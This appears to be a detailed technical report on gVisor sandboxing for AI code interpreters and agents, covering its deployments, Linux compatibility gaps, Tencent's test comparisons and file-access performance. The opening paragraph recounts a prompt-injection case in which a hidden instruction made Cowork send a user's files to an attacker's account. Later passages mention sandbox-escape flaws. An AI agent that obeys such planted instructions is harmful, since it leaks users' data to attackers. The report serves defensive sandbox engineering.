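Anthropic also reports that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisor have been dependable, while a proxy it wrote itself failed. In Cowork, that proxy let a hidden instruction send a user's files to an attacker's account. The report is some evidence of gVisor's reliability because Anthropic runs it for hostile users, but it covers only failures that Anthropic noticed.

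Claude Code also has a version that runs on Anthropic's servers. A researcher examined it the day after its release in October 2025, as described in *Peeking Inside Claude Code on the Web's Sandbox*. gVisor's name appeared in the boot log, and the machine's product name was Google Compute Engine, Google's service for renting virtual machines. Sandboxed code can read the host's product name under gVisor, so the two findings together indicate that gVisor ran inside a rented virtual machine. An attacker who got past gVisor would still have been inside that virtual machine.

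The researcher drew gVisor inside a Docker container because a marker file showed that Docker was involved. Usually, the container's programs run inside gVisor instead, and that arrangement would leave the same marker file.

This October observation is probably out of date. In summer 2026, Willison gave Claude Code on the web a research task, and the model's notes described its environment as "itself a Firecracker guest". They gave the kernel version as 6.18.5, with "fc" in the name, which is nothing like gVisor's fixed version number. Models can make mistakes, but such a specific version is unlikely to be one. Anthropic seems to have replaced gVisor with Firecracker for this service within a year.

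Anthropic also rents out agents under the name Claude Managed Agents. Pluto Security, a security company, examined the April 2026 test version and concluded that gVisor was its security boundary. Programs inside the sandbox could run as root and had no seccomp filter of their own, which Pluto Security considered deliberate. The missing filter is presumably not the separate one on the Sentry's host calls. Pluto Security also said that Cowork runs on gVisor, which contradicts Anthropic's account. This possible error concerns a different product, but it is a reason to treat the rest of the analysis with some care.

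### Tencent, Modal and Ant Group

Tencent trains its agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a programming task, a sandbox runs the code, and the training program rewards the model based on the result. On 23 April 2026, Tan and colleagues wrote that gVisor was Tencent's default sandbox for this training and that the company ran millions of these sandboxes a day, after extensive tests of Linux compatibility. This code is AI-written, but their statement does not cover assistants that run code for the public. A training system has no hostile users, though a model may still try things that nobody intended.

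Modal sells computing time to developers, many of whom build AI products. gVisor's list quotes Modal's security documentation, which describes its computing jobs as "containerized and virtualized using gVisor". Perot and Chen name Modal, Google and DigitalOcean as the companies that sell general-purpose computing inside gVisor. An AI company that rents sandboxes from Modal would therefore use gVisor indirectly, even if it never mentions gVisor. Modal has committed to helping maintain gVisor, so the company is unlikely to drop it soon.

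There is strong evidence that Ant Group uses gVisor at large scale, but the deployment Tan and He described in December 2021 ran payment services. That deployment is not evidence that Ant runs AI-written code in gVisor, although the company may do so by now.

Perot and Chen claim far more broadly that nearly all large technology companies use gVisor internally for tasks such as running code snippets and reinforcement learning. They may well know this from their contacts at those companies, but they name only a few, so outsiders cannot check the claim for the rest.

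### Smaller companies on the list

Several of the smaller companies on gVisor's list run code for AI agents. Beam rents out sandboxes that keep their state between uses. Deductive AI makes agents that investigate faults in computer systems, and runs the code they write in disposable sandboxes with a separate layer of network isolation. Tines runs each execution in a new, single-use sandbox that starts from a saved state. Northflank uses gVisor for GPU work on machines without nested virtualisation.

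Others use gVisor to isolate code or files that come from people. Snowflake, a data company, uses it to run Python functions that customers write to work next to their data. Grist, which makes an online spreadsheet, uses it to separate documents from each other and from the network. The Freedom of the Press Foundation uses it in Dangerzone, a program that turns suspicious documents into safe PDFs for journalists. These uses are technically close to the spreadsheet job, since each involves processing a stranger's file or program without trusting it.

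A place on the list is weak evidence by itself, because companies can add themselves and most entries are undated. Some entries do not involve a sandbox. Tailscale, which makes private networking software, and Docker's Mac version use only gVisor's netstack, as a networking library.

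## Which programs fail or behave differently under gVisor?

Most Python scripts give the same result under gVisor as on Linux. The exceptions are usually programs that manage other programs, measure the machine they run on or need special hardware. A few contain timing bugs that gVisor's slower system calls expose.

Some gaps are unavoidable when people reimplement Linux. Programs depend on details of its behavior that no manual fully lists, such as which error code a call returns and which fields of a record it leaves unchanged. gVisor's developers wrote the Sentry from scratch, so they have to reproduce each detail deliberately. Linux also keeps adding system calls. syscall.sh's *Linux System Call Tables by Architecture* lists 369 for x86-64 in versions up to 7.3, at least 19 more than gVisor's own list for that architecture mentions.

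Other reimplementations of Linux are also incomplete. *Linux Compatibility*, from the documentation for the Asterinas kernel, lists over 230 supported system calls and permanently rules out loading Linux kernel modules. Gramine, a system for running single applications, implements about 170 of some 360 system calls, many of them only partly, because real programs seldom use the missing parts. Perot and Chen consider gVisor the most mature implementation of Linux after Linux itself, and these numbers make that plausible.

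gVisor's developers look for differences from Linux by testing, which finds only the differences that the tests cover. The system-call tests run on both Linux and gVisor. Before implementing a new call, contributors should write its test and check that it passes on Linux. According to gVisor's *Applications*, each release also goes through the regression tests of Python, Java, Node.js, PHP and Go.

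### Missing and partial system calls

gVisor's list for ordinary x86 servers shows at least partial support for 274 of 350 system calls, up from about 200 in 2018 and 237 in late 2019. gVisor's list for ARM servers shows 250 of 294. Neither list has a date, but the ARM list is evidently newer, because it includes some scheduling calls that the x86 list still gives as missing.

A missing system call rarely stops a program. Linux itself has dropped, deprecated or never implemented more than a dozen of the 76 calls missing on x86. Others reboot the machine, set its clock or load kernel modules, which a sandbox should refuse anyway. Many of the remaining calls are newer alternatives to calls that gVisor does support. Most language runtimes and libraries try the newer call, get an error and use the older one.

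The lists also make support look more complete than it is. On ARM, 60 of the 250 calls have only partial support, and some of these are stubs, meaning gVisor accepts the call but does little or nothing. *package syscalls*, part of the source code's documentation, shows that a programmer labels each call as supported or partly supported, so the labels are not test results. The device-control call ioctl is labeled "Full Support", although most of its commands are for devices gVisor doesn't have.

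A partial call can cause more trouble than a missing one, because the program gets no error and carries on:

- getrusage does not report peak memory, so a script that measures its own memory use this way gets no usable figure.
- sched_setaffinity, which ties a thread to particular processors, is a stub.
- setrlimit accepts some limits on a process that gVisor then does not enforce.
- msync does not guarantee that changed data reach the disk, which matters to a database that writes through mapped memory.
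- inotify, which tells a program when files change, reports only changes made inside the sandbox.

The inotify gap can affect a user who uploads a second spreadsheet during a session. If the provider writes the file into the container's directory from the host, a program watching the directory will not detect it. The file may not appear at all, because the Sentry caches its own view of the directory. gVisor's troubleshooting advice is to share the root file system with the host. Kubernetes' copy command avoids the problem by writing the file from inside the sandbox, and a provider can do the same.

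Similarly, control groups inside gVisor measure each process's use of memory and processor time but don't limit it. The operator can limit the sandbox as a whole from the host, but can't stop one process inside it from taking memory that another needs.

### Missing files, devices and modules

Linux presents much of its internal state as text files in the directories /proc and /sys. gVisor generates its own versions of these files but omits some. A library that looks for a missing file may report an error or fall back on a little-tested method. gVisor's developers can usually fix this easily by adding a file with a fixed value.

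Some gaps follow from gVisor's design. The Sentry cannot load kernel modules, because they are compiled to become part of the Linux kernel and the Sentry is a Go program. It also has no driver for disk formats such as ext4, so a script cannot mount a disk image, although the operator can mount it on the host and share the files with the sandbox. Programs inside gVisor cannot use KVM, so emulators must run without hardware virtualisation.

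The following table shows the state of the features that operators ask about most often.

| Feature | State in gVisor | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| io_uring | Off by default; basic input and output when on | Default sandbox rejected it in May 2026 |
| eBPF | Not supported | Undated call lists |
| Docker inside gVisor | Partial | Tested with Docker 29.6.1, 2026 |
| systemd | Works experimentally, needs a flag | September 2026 |
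| Debuggers | ptrace works except for two options | Undated call lists |
| Hardware performance counters | Not supported | Undated call lists |
| GPU libraries | NVIDIA GPUs and Google's TPUs only | Undated documentation |

eBPF lets a program load small pieces of code into the Linux kernel, mainly to trace other software or inspect network traffic. gVisor refuses the call. Tools that rely on eBPF therefore fail, and so does perf, the usual Linux profiler, when it asks for the processor's counters. A data-analysis script needs neither.

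For years gVisor could not run systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux distributions. On 17 September 2026, El Kochta and Chand announced on gVisor's *Blog* that systemd now works with Ubuntu, Debian and Red Hat images. They also showed the GNOME desktop running. The operator must turn on an experimental setting, `--mount-cgroup-v2`.

Their screenshot also shows the kernel version as 4.19.0-gvisor. Older releases reported 4.4.0, the number in OpenAI's bug-bounty rules, so 4.4.0 no longer identifies every gVisor sandbox. Software that requires a recent kernel may still fail to start, because 4.19 dates from 2018.

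To run inside the sandbox, Docker needs iptables, Linux's older interface for packet-filtering rules. gVisor's developers aim to support the parts of iptables that Docker needs, but not necessarily the rest, so other tools that set firewall rules may fail.

GPU libraries reach NVIDIA's driver through the Sentry, which passes on only the commands it recognises. A library that sends any other command will fail, even if the driver supports that command. Ollama, the usual program for running language models locally, is compatible according to gVisor's list of tested applications, but it's unclear from the list whether the test used a GPU.

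### What a code interpreter's users run

NumPy and pandas work, as Andronchik and Lokhmakov's loading test showed.

Programs can run slowly because the processor count that Python gets from the system may be much larger than the share the operator has allotted. In June 2026, ChatGPT's container reported 56 processors but did about as much work as four. A numerical library that starts one thread per reported processor would start 56 threads, which would compete for the capacity of four processors. Tan and colleagues give the same warning about pip and pytest, the usual Python tools for installing packages and running tests. The provider can fix this by setting the number of threads.

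Jupyter, the notebook program that many data analysts use, keeps a Python process running between steps and exchanges messages with it over sockets. gVisor supports the system calls this needs, but a missing file did affect notebooks. Wurlitzer, a library that captures the output of C code so a notebook can display it, looks for /proc/sys/fs/pipe-max-size, which gVisor lacked until Tencent contributed it.

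There is less evidence on headless browsers, which scripts control without a visible window. A post of 15 April 2026 on gVisor's blog describes three AI agents that browse the web with every component in a gVisor sandbox. But the tested applications include no browsers, and browsers have unusual requirements because they run each page in a sandbox of their own. A provider should test the exact browser version it plans to offer.

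Databases tested and rated compatible with gVisor include PostgreSQL 18.4, MySQL 9.7.1, MariaDB 12.3.2 and Redis 8.8.0. The developers call their list of tested programs best-effort and do not promise that every function of a program works.

Compilers work too, as they did for ChatGPT's C programs in June. Problems come from build tools that run many compilers at once. Tan and colleagues recommend running fewer parallel jobs with CMake and giving the Scala tool sbt a larger stack and more time for its first compilation. They found that Cargo, npm and yarn, the package installers for Rust and JavaScript, usually need no special treatment. Maven, which installs Java packages, often failed because a download timed out or a server refused the request. They advise filling Maven's local store of packages beforehand, which would help in any sandbox with restricted network access.

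Ping fails unless the operator turns on raw sockets.

### Tencent's 74,379 comparisons

The best evidence on compatibility comes from Tencent, which needed to know whether gVisor would distort the training of its AI agents. An agent's reward depends on a software project's own tests, so if a test fails because of the sandbox, the agent is trained on a wrong reward.

Tencent's engineers ran 74,379 cases from ten collections of programming tasks under both runc, the ordinary container runtime, and gVisor's runsc. They then fixed the problems they found and tested gVisor again. The table shows the share of cases that passed in the five largest collections and overall.

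| Collection | Cases | runc | gVisor before fixes | gVisor after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% |
| SWE-rebench | 21,336 | 83.33% | 83.33% | 83.77% |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% |
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 86.75% | 88.27% | 88.27% |
| SWE-bench_Not_Verified | 1,794 | 97.94% | 97.94% | 97.94% |
| All ten | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% |

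About 13 percent of the cases failed on plain Linux, so an operator who tested only gVisor would have blamed it for those failures.

After the fixes, gVisor passed about 97 more cases than runc (0.13 percentage points), with almost all of the difference coming from SWE-rebench. gVisor cannot be more compatible with Linux than Linux itself, so the difference must be mostly noise, for example from tests that fail at random. This noise could also hide some cases that still fail only on gVisor. In Multi-SWE-RL, gVisor still passed about 65 fewer cases than runc. Nearly three-quarters of that collection failed on both, so those cases could not reveal a fault in gVisor. Tencent attributes the low pass rate to its own test framework, which it was still adapting.

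The results support Tencent's conclusion that it loses almost no correctness by replacing runc with gVisor. But they apply to gVisor with Tencent's fixes, and to software projects that run without GPUs.

### How AI agents sorted the causes

Thousands of cases behaved differently under the two runtimes, too many for engineers to investigate by hand. Tencent gave most of the work to AI coding agents, in four stages:

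1. The system ran each case under runc and runsc and kept the logs and exit codes.
2. A filter removed random differences and kept the cases that failed only under gVisor.
3. A language model read the logs together with the relevant source code, including that of Linux, and wrote a report on the cause.
4. The system passed each report on according to the cause, for example as a gVisor bug to fix or a faulty test to correct.

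A full report contained a minimal way to reproduce the failure, a comparison with Linux's behaviour and a suggested fix, followed by the result of a new test run. Engineers reviewed the proposed changes and looked closely at more than 100 representative cases. Tan and colleagues do not say how often the model named the wrong cause.

The 100 cases were sorted into six groups. Bugs in gVisor and missing system calls or files need a change to gVisor, and differences in clocks and timers sometimes do. The other three groups are race conditions in the programs, differences in configuration, and faulty tests. No count was published for any group.

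Tencent concludes that most apparent compatibility problems are not caused by gVisor. This is true across all failures, since most also occurred under runc, but it is less clear for the cases in which the two runtimes differed. Before the fixes, gVisor's pass rate was 1.6 percentage points below runc's, and the gVisor problems that Tencent fixed accounted for about 1.7 percent of all cases. Counted by cases, gVisor itself seems to have caused most of the original gap.

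A few causes produced many of these failures, so one fix could repair hundreds of cases. The failures were concentrated in a few projects, such as the Python library `trio`. SWE-smith and Multi-SWE-RL together account for about 90% of the improvement.

### Typical bugs and fixes

The most damaging bug involved poll, a system call that waits for activity on a list of open files and connections. For each one, the program fills in a field with the events to watch for, and Linux writes what happened into a second field. gVisor also changed the first field. As a result, libevent, a library that many network programs use, failed to remove a closed connection from its list. Every later call then returned immediately with an error, and the program called again without pausing.

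Tencent noticed the effect as high processor use across its cluster. In every agent's container, the terminal program tmux was using 96.6 percent of a core while idle, and this dropped to zero after the fix. A test that checks only results would have missed the problem because tmux still worked.

The file-synchronisation program syncthing exposed two gaps in gVisor. gVisor did not implement copy_file_range, which copies data between files inside the kernel, so 16 tests failed with "function not implemented". Another test timed out because gVisor sent no notification when a program emptied a file. Tencent says it fixed both, but gVisor's ARM list still marks copy_file_range as missing. Either the list is older than the fix or the fix has not reached the public version.

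Agents also type into terminals, and Tencent found several differences between gVisor's terminals and Linux's. For example, Ctrl-C still sent a signal after a program had disabled that behavior, and closing a terminal did not notify the programs running in it. Tencent has contributed more than ten fixes to the public version of gVisor.

Some failures had nothing to do with gVisor's code. An Android project used the build tool Gradle to delete old files and run tests in a single command with eight parallel workers. One worker sometimes tried to delete a directory while another was still writing to it. Tan and colleagues believe that gVisor's slower system calls made this collision more likely, but the command also failed in five of seven runs under runc, and they give no failure rate for gVisor. Running the deletion and the tests as separate commands solved the problem.

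### Finding the cause of a failure

An operator should start as Tencent did, by running the same command in the same image under runc. Runc lacks gVisor's protection, so untrusted scripts should run on a disposable machine that holds no one else's data.

One run under each runtime is not enough to show that gVisor causes a failure. One of Tencent's tests, for the website generator Jekyll, passed under runc and failed under gVisor. It failed about a third of the time regardless of runtime, depending on the random order of the tests. Such a test would pass three times in a row 30 percent of the time, and ten times in a row less than 2 percent of the time.

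If a program fails only under gVisor, the operator can check the debug log next. With the options --debug and --strace, runsc logs the program's system calls and their results. The operator looks for calls that returned "function not implemented" and for files in /proc or /sys that the program could not find. The first such error may not be the cause, since libraries often try a new call and then fall back on an old one. An error shortly before the crash is more likely to be the cause if the program did not try an alternative afterward. If nothing is obviously missing, the operator can compare the log with a system call trace of the same program on Linux to find where the two runs differ.

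The remedy depends on the cause. A race condition has to be fixed in the program or its build command, and the fix is worthwhile even for users who never run gVisor. The operator can enable a disabled feature such as raw sockets with a setting, but has to decide whether the program justifies the extra attack surface. Programs that need eBPF or a kernel module should run in a virtual machine, which is why Google keeps a second environment for Cloud Run.

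The remaining failures are bugs in gVisor. The developers ask that bug reports include the full command and, if possible, the debug log. On Hacker News, a commenter from Modal called missing or inaccurate system calls gVisor's "achilles heel" but found them manageable if the user knows how to debug and modify a kernel, partly because the developers respond quickly. Tencent and Modal employ people who can do this, but a small provider may have to wait for somebody else's fix.

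## What does file access cost a data-analysis job?

How much gVisor slows a job's file access depends mainly on how many files the job opens. The user's spreadsheet is one file, however large. But to read it, Python must first import pandas, which means finding, opening and reading a separate file for each of the library's many modules. According to gVisor's *Production guide*, file access is usually the part of a sandboxed program that gVisor slows most.

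### The path through the Gofer

Google built the Gofer for its own data centres, where programs in gVisor needed files from remote storage. That storage requires keys, and the developers did not want them inside a process that hostile code might take over, so they gave them to the Gofer, a separate, trusted process. Ranjan explains in *Faster filesystem access with Directfs* (2023) that Google kept this arrangement when it released runsc, although an ordinary container's files are on the host's own disk and need no keys.

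With directfs off, a script that opens and reads /data/sales.csv sets off these steps:

1. The platform catches the call, and the Sentry looks up the path in its own copy of the directory tree.
2. The Sentry sends the Gofer a message asking for the file.
3. The host kernel wakes the Gofer, which checks the request and opens the file with a host call of its own.
4. The Gofer returns the open descriptor, and the Sentry gives the script a file number that is valid only inside the sandbox.
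5. When the script reads, the Sentry makes a host call on that descriptor and delivers the data. The Gofer takes no further part.

A job that reads a one-gigabyte file uses the Gofer only when it opens the file, while a job that imports a thousand small modules uses it a thousand times. Creating a file also goes through the Gofer.

*Rootfs Overlay* (Ranjan, 2023) splits the time a Gofer request takes into two parts. The first is the message between the Sentry and the Gofer, which requires the kernel to schedule the Gofer and both processes to pack and unpack data. The second is the Gofer's host call. The Sentry caches the directory tree, so it can often get a file's size or date from memory, but it still needs the Gofer to create a directory or rename a file on the host.

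### Measurements from 2019 and 2021

Young, Zhu and colleagues measured each part of this path at the University of Wisconsin in 2019, in *The True Cost of Containing*. Their server had two 8-core Intel E5-2630 processors and ran Ubuntu 16.04 with Docker 18.09.3. To time each route separately, they wrote three versions of a call that reads the clock: one answered in the Sentry, one that made a host call and one that went through the Gofer. They also opened and closed the same file 100,000 times. The file was in memory, so the results don't include disk delays.

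| Operation | Ordinary container | gVisor, within the Sentry | gVisor, with a host call | gVisor, through the Gofer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the clock (KVM) | 0.29 µs | 0.63 µs | 5.96 µs | 45.5 µs |
| Opening and closing a file | 2.40 µs | 28.4 µs | not tested | 518 µs |

Opening and closing a file through the Gofer took 216 times as long as in an ordinary container. It took as long as reading the clock eleven times by the same route, which suggests that gVisor exchanged many messages for each file.

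gVisor was far slower than an ordinary container for small reads, but it was nearly as fast at about 64 kilobytes per read for files in the Sentry's memory, and at about 1 megabyte for files on the host. The researchers also imported nine Python libraries, including NumPy and matplotlib. Imports from the host usually took two to four times as long as in an ordinary container. Putting the libraries in the Sentry's memory beforehand made imports 40 to 70 percent faster than from the host.

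Two years later, *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* reported similar results on a server with two AMD EPYC 7542 processors, a fast NVMe disk and Ubuntu 20.04. Secure containers, which in this study included gVisor and Kata Containers, had their largest performance losses in input and output. File access also caused large differences between platforms in early runs of a video-encoding job meant to test processor speed, so the researchers chose a setting that needed more computation.

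gVisor's developers have since replaced the protocol and the file-system layer that both studies measured. A provider should not use the old figures to predict the speed of a current release.

### Fewer messages

The Sentry and the Gofer originally communicated in a modified version of 9P, a protocol from the research operating system Plan 9. The Sentry looked up a path one part at a time and sent a message for each part. The path to one pandas module, /usr/lib/python3/dist-packages/pandas/core/frame.py, has seven parts, so finding it took at least seven messages. Young and colleagues measured 45.5 microseconds for the Gofer route. At that rate, seven messages would take about 0.3 milliseconds before the script had read anything.

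*Improved gVisor file system performance for GKE, Cloud Run, App Engine* (Ranjan and Voznika, 2023) describes how gVisor's developers sped up file access. They rewrote the Sentry's file-system layer so that it could pass a whole path at once, and replaced the 9P protocol with LISAFS, which resolves the path in a single message and uses less memory. The Gofer still opened every file, and the Sentry's filter still blocked the Sentry from opening any itself.

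Google introduced LISAFS on App Engine in August 2022, and new instances started more than 25 percent faster on average. Ranjan and Voznika list Python programs with many imports among those that benefit. In December 2022, they also compiled two large C++ projects in an environment like Google's Kubernetes service. gVisor came closer to the speed of an ordinary container wherever they put the source code.

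One of those places was a bind mount, a host directory that the operator makes visible inside the container. Other programs on the host can change this directory at any time, so by default gVisor checks on each access whether its cached copy is still correct. It skips this check for the root file system, which holds the image's contents, because normally nothing outside the container changes them. The same file can therefore be slower to open in a bind mount than in the image.

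### New files stay in the sandbox

A container's image is read-only. When a script changes or creates a file in the root file system, the change goes into a separate upper layer, which Docker deletes with the container. gVisor used to keep this layer on the host, so each temporary file had to go through the Gofer even though it would soon be deleted.

In May 2023, gVisor's developers moved the upper layer into the Sentry by default. The Sentry now creates, renames and deletes files in that layer in its records, without the Gofer or a host call. If the files' contents stay in memory, a script that writes a lot of data can exhaust the container's memory limit, so by default the Sentry keeps them all in one file on the host, which it maps into its address space and can use like memory. It hides this file from the script but puts it where Kubernetes can count it against the container's disk limit.

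Ranjan tested the change on a Google desktop computer with the KVM platform. It cut the running time of a stress test, in which 20 processes created and altered files, from 262.79 seconds to 3.18. In a more ordinary job, compiling the C++ library Abseil, the overlay halved the time that gVisor added. Ranjan warns against extrapolating from the stress test, though unpacking an archive of several thousand files is a fairly similar workload.

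This change put more file-system code in the Sentry without requiring a looser filter on the Sentry's host calls. CVE-2026-95702, the flaw that let an attacker run code in the Sentry, was found in the overlay in 2026.

The overlay doesn't speed up imports, because pandas is in the read-only image. It also doesn't speed up access to files in bind mounts unless the operator extends the overlay to those mounts.

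### Opening files without the Gofer

Directfs makes it faster to open files that already exist. When the sandbox starts, the Gofer prepares the container's file tree and passes the Sentry a descriptor for each mount. The Sentry then opens files itself, starting from one of these descriptors, without sending a message or switching to another process. *Goferless Filesystem Available* (Ranjan, 2023) announced directfs, which became an option in March 2023 and was the default by the end of June.

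This time the developers gave up some protection. Besides loosening the Sentry's filter, as described earlier, they had to give the Sentry the Gofer's power to override file permissions (the Linux capabilities CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE and CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH). The Sentry's own root directory is empty, and it cannot use ".." or a malicious link to escape the container's files. But Linux's file isolation now enforces this, whereas before the filter would have rejected the call.

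Ranjan concludes that directfs does not compromise security. gVisor's *Filesystem*, the current manual page, describes the protection with directfs on as reasonable but states that turning it off increases protection. The manual is more accurate, because with directfs on, an attacker who has taken over the Sentry faces one fewer barrier.

Ranjan measured the gain on systrap, with files in bind mounts, but did not name the machine. Reading a file's metadata became more than twice as fast. The gains were smaller in more realistic tests, where a set of ordinary workloads took 12 percent less time and loading a Ruby program took 17 percent less. The baseline was a Gofer that already used LISAFS, so these gains are in addition to the earlier ones.

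### Images the Sentry can read itself

A provider can also pack the whole image into a single file in EROFS, a read-only file-system format. The Sentry maps that file into its memory and interprets the format itself. To open a pandas module, it looks up the name and finds the contents in memory, without sending a message or making a host call. The host kernel has to load a part of the image from disk only when the Sentry first reads it.

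If no other mount needs the Gofer, gVisor can run without one. That removes the process through which CVE-2026-96812 gave access to a host device. But the Sentry then has to parse the image, and an attacker could use a hostile image to exploit a bug in that code. A code interpreter's provider normally builds the image, so the trade-off looks favourable for this use.

gVisor recommends EROFS for the read-only layer beneath the overlay but gives no timings. The nearest measurement is the 2019 test with libraries already in the Sentry's memory. It supports the idea without showing how much a current release would gain over directfs.

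### Tests from 2025 and 2026

There are few recent measurements from outside the gVisor project, and none isolates the overhead of opening a file. In *Memory Snapshots*, Belotti (2025) describes how Modal starts Python programs in gVisor. Importing PyTorch, a machine-learning library, makes 26,000 system calls, and a small program that imports it takes about 5 seconds to start.

Only part of that delay comes from gVisor. Modal's image files come from a FUSE server, an ordinary program that supplies a file system to Linux, and it may have to fetch a file over the network. Even at the 6 microseconds that a host call took in 2019, 26,000 calls add up to 0.16 seconds. Opening the files takes longer than that, but PyTorch's own start-up work and the storage behind gVisor probably account for most of the 5 seconds.

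*Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents in healthcare, reports a slowdown of roughly 20 to 40 percent for sequential file reads on Kubernetes with gVisor. This hardly affected those agents, because they spend 0.5 to 3 seconds waiting for each answer from the model. A data-analysis script has no such wait while it is loading data, so the slowdown is more noticeable.

A file benchmark can easily mislead, as a discussion between Junior and Koopmans in August 2026 shows. Junior used the disk-testing program fio to read and write 4-kilobyte pieces at random positions in a 512-megabyte file, and gVisor came out five to six times faster than an ordinary container. Turning off the overlay and directfs made little difference. Koopmans replied that something had to be wrong.

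Junior had set the test to use direct I/O, which is supposed to bypass the host's page cache. One possible explanation is that the ordinary container waited for the disk while gVisor got its data from memory, though the discussion did not settle this. Anyone running such a comparison should check that both runtimes use the disk.

### Kernel patches that other users lack

The private Linux patches at Google, Ant Group and Modal also affect how to read published benchmarks. Perot and Chen wrote in October 2026 that users without the patches often find that programs with heavy input and output run slower, and get a poor first impression.

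Perot and Chen don't list the patches, but Google's public proposals give an idea of what they are like. One is the 2022 change to KVM. Another, *Allow executing code and syscalls in another address space* (Vagin, 2021), would have let the Sentry run the script's code and regain control at the next system call without ptrace, the debugger interface. In a simple loop, Vagin found this more than five times as fast as ptrace. Another kernel developer objected that the proposed interface did not fit its intended uses well. Users of standard Linux have had part of this speedup since systrap replaced ptrace.

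The patches limit what a provider can learn from published figures. Ant, which reported that most of its applications lost less than 1 percent, runs a modified kernel, and so does Modal, which published start-up times. Google's Kubernetes service also uses a custom gVisor platform. The patches matter less in a comparison of two gVisor versions on the same kernel, such as the one for LISAFS on App Engine, because the kernel affects both versions. But such a comparison doesn't show how much slower gVisor on standard Linux is than an ordinary container.

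The academic studies have the opposite weakness, since they tested obsolete versions of gVisor on Ubuntu. The disk test in gVisor's old Performance Guide shows little about gVisor because the disk was the bottleneck on the test machine, a four-processor virtual machine running Debian 9. A provider on a standard kernel therefore has to measure its own jobs.

### A worked example

A simple model can show which jobs are worth measuring:

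time under gVisor = time on plain Linux + (system calls × extra cost of each) + (file opens × extra cost of each)

Most of the timings below come from the measurements above. The 2019 study gives about 6 microseconds extra for a system call that needs the host, 516 for an open through the Gofer and 26 for an open within the Sentry. Tan and He's KVM test gives 0.8 microseconds for a call that the Sentry handles alone. The time for an open with directfs is assumed to be the Sentry's 26 microseconds plus the time for four host calls.

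| Where the files are | Extra per system call | Extra per open |
|---|---|---|
| On the host, with the Gofer of 2019 | 6 µs | 516 µs |
| On the host, with directfs | 6 µs | 50 µs (assumed) |
| Inside the Sentry | 0.8 µs | 26 µs |

The three jobs are importing pandas, reading a 1-gigabyte Parquet file in 1-megabyte pieces, and writing 5,000 small files. Parquet is a compact format for large tables. The counts of calls and opens, and the times on plain Linux, are all assumptions.

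| Job | Plain Linux | System calls | Opens | Gofer of 2019 | Directfs | Inside the Sentry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import pandas | 0.5 s | 10,000 | 1,500 | 1.33 s | 0.64 s | 0.55 s |
| Read one Parquet file | 3 s | 1,000 | 1 | 3.01 s | 3.01 s | 3.00 s |
| Write 5,000 files | 0.5 s | 20,000 | 5,000 | 3.20 s | 0.87 s | 0.65 s |

Importing pandas with directfs adds 10,000 × 6 µs = 0.06 seconds for calls and 1,500 × 50 µs = 0.075 seconds for opens. With the old Gofer, the import takes 2.7 times as long as on plain Linux, within the two-to-four-times range that Young and colleagues measured. The assumed 10,000 calls is also plausible, since the Sentry made about 13,000 host calls each time Python loaded pandas and NumPy in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's test.

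gVisor adds almost no time to reading the Parquet file because the job opens it once and reads it in large pieces. If a library read the same file 4 kilobytes at a time, it would make 250,000 calls, and gVisor would add 1.5 seconds. The private kernels would help in that case. Vagin's proposed change to KVM would have saved 2.6 microseconds per host call. That would have cut 0.65 seconds from the 1.5, but only 0.03 seconds from the pandas import.

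The model leaves out the time spent moving the data, which matters more for Parquet than the calls do. If plain reading takes half a second of the 3 seconds, a slowdown of 20 to 40 percent, as in *Caging the Agents*, would add 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. The model also leaves out page faults, which add time when pandas unpacks the data into new memory, and it covers only files already in the host's page cache. On a machine that has just started, waiting for the disk could take longer than everything in the table.

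Writing many files is the job most sensitive to the settings. With the default overlay, the last column applies to new files in the root file system. If the script writes to a bind mount so that the provider can collect the results, the directfs column applies. The script can instead write its 5,000 charts to a temporary directory, pack them into one archive and copy only the archive to the bind mount.

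### Settings for a code interpreter

The defaults, directfs and the disk-backed overlay, already suit most code interpreters. The other settings mostly use more memory to save time.

| Setting | What gets faster | Cost in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Overlay in memory (`--overlay2=root:memory`) | Writing temporary files, if the disk is slow | All the data written |
| EROFS image | Imports | The parts of the image in use |
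| Exclusive bind mounts (`--file-access-mounts=exclusive`) | Repeated access to data sets | More cached file records |
| Larger directory cache (`--dcache=5000`) | Opening the same files again | Up to 5,000 unused entries |
| Restoring a saved sandbox | Start-up, including imports | The saved memory of the process |

In a container with 4 gigabytes of memory, a script that writes 1 gigabyte of temporary files to a memory overlay has only 3 gigabytes left for its tables. The operator can cap the overlay's size, in which case the script runs out of disk space before it runs out of memory. A disk-backed overlay also avoids most host calls, so the additional gain from using memory may be small. gVisor's *Filesystem Snapshots* also can't save the files in a memory overlay, because they require an overlay on disk.

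An EROFS image takes less memory than its size suggests because the host loads only the pages that sandboxes have used, and sandboxes that map the same file can share those pages. This sharing also allows the page-cache leak described earlier. A provider can prevent the leak by giving each customer a separate copy of the image, but then it loses the memory saved by sharing pages between customers.

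The exclusive setting makes the Sentry rely on its cache for every bind mount in the sandbox. This works well for a fixed data set, but it is wrong for a directory where the provider places uploads from the host during a session, because the script may then read old data or damage the new file.

The directory cache normally holds 1,000 unused entries per mount. In the worked example, importing pandas opens 1,500 files, so many of their entries could be gone by the time a second Python process in the same sandbox needs them. With the `--dcache` option, all mounts share one cache of the chosen size.

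A provider can avoid repeating imports by starting Python, importing the usual libraries and saving the sandbox, then beginning each session from that copy. At Modal, this cut the PyTorch program's median start-up time from about 5 seconds to 1.05 seconds. In November 2026, gVisor's developers reported restoring a 2-gibibyte sandbox in 939 milliseconds from disk, down from 5,106 milliseconds, and in 71 milliseconds if the host already had the snapshot in its page cache. For the faster restore, a provider has to keep those 2 gibibytes in memory on each machine. Compression is off by default because it slows the process, according to gVisor's *checkpoint restore*, so the snapshot also takes up its full size on disk.

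A snapshot is tied to the features of the processor it was made on, which is one reason Modal keeps several for the same program. Every session restored from one snapshot also starts with the same state in memory. Belotti warns that this can break programs that rely on randomness. If Python had already seeded its random-number generator before the snapshot, two customers would get the same "random" numbers. The provider should therefore reseed the generator after each restore and take the snapshot before any user's data enters the sandbox.

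## What does network access cost?

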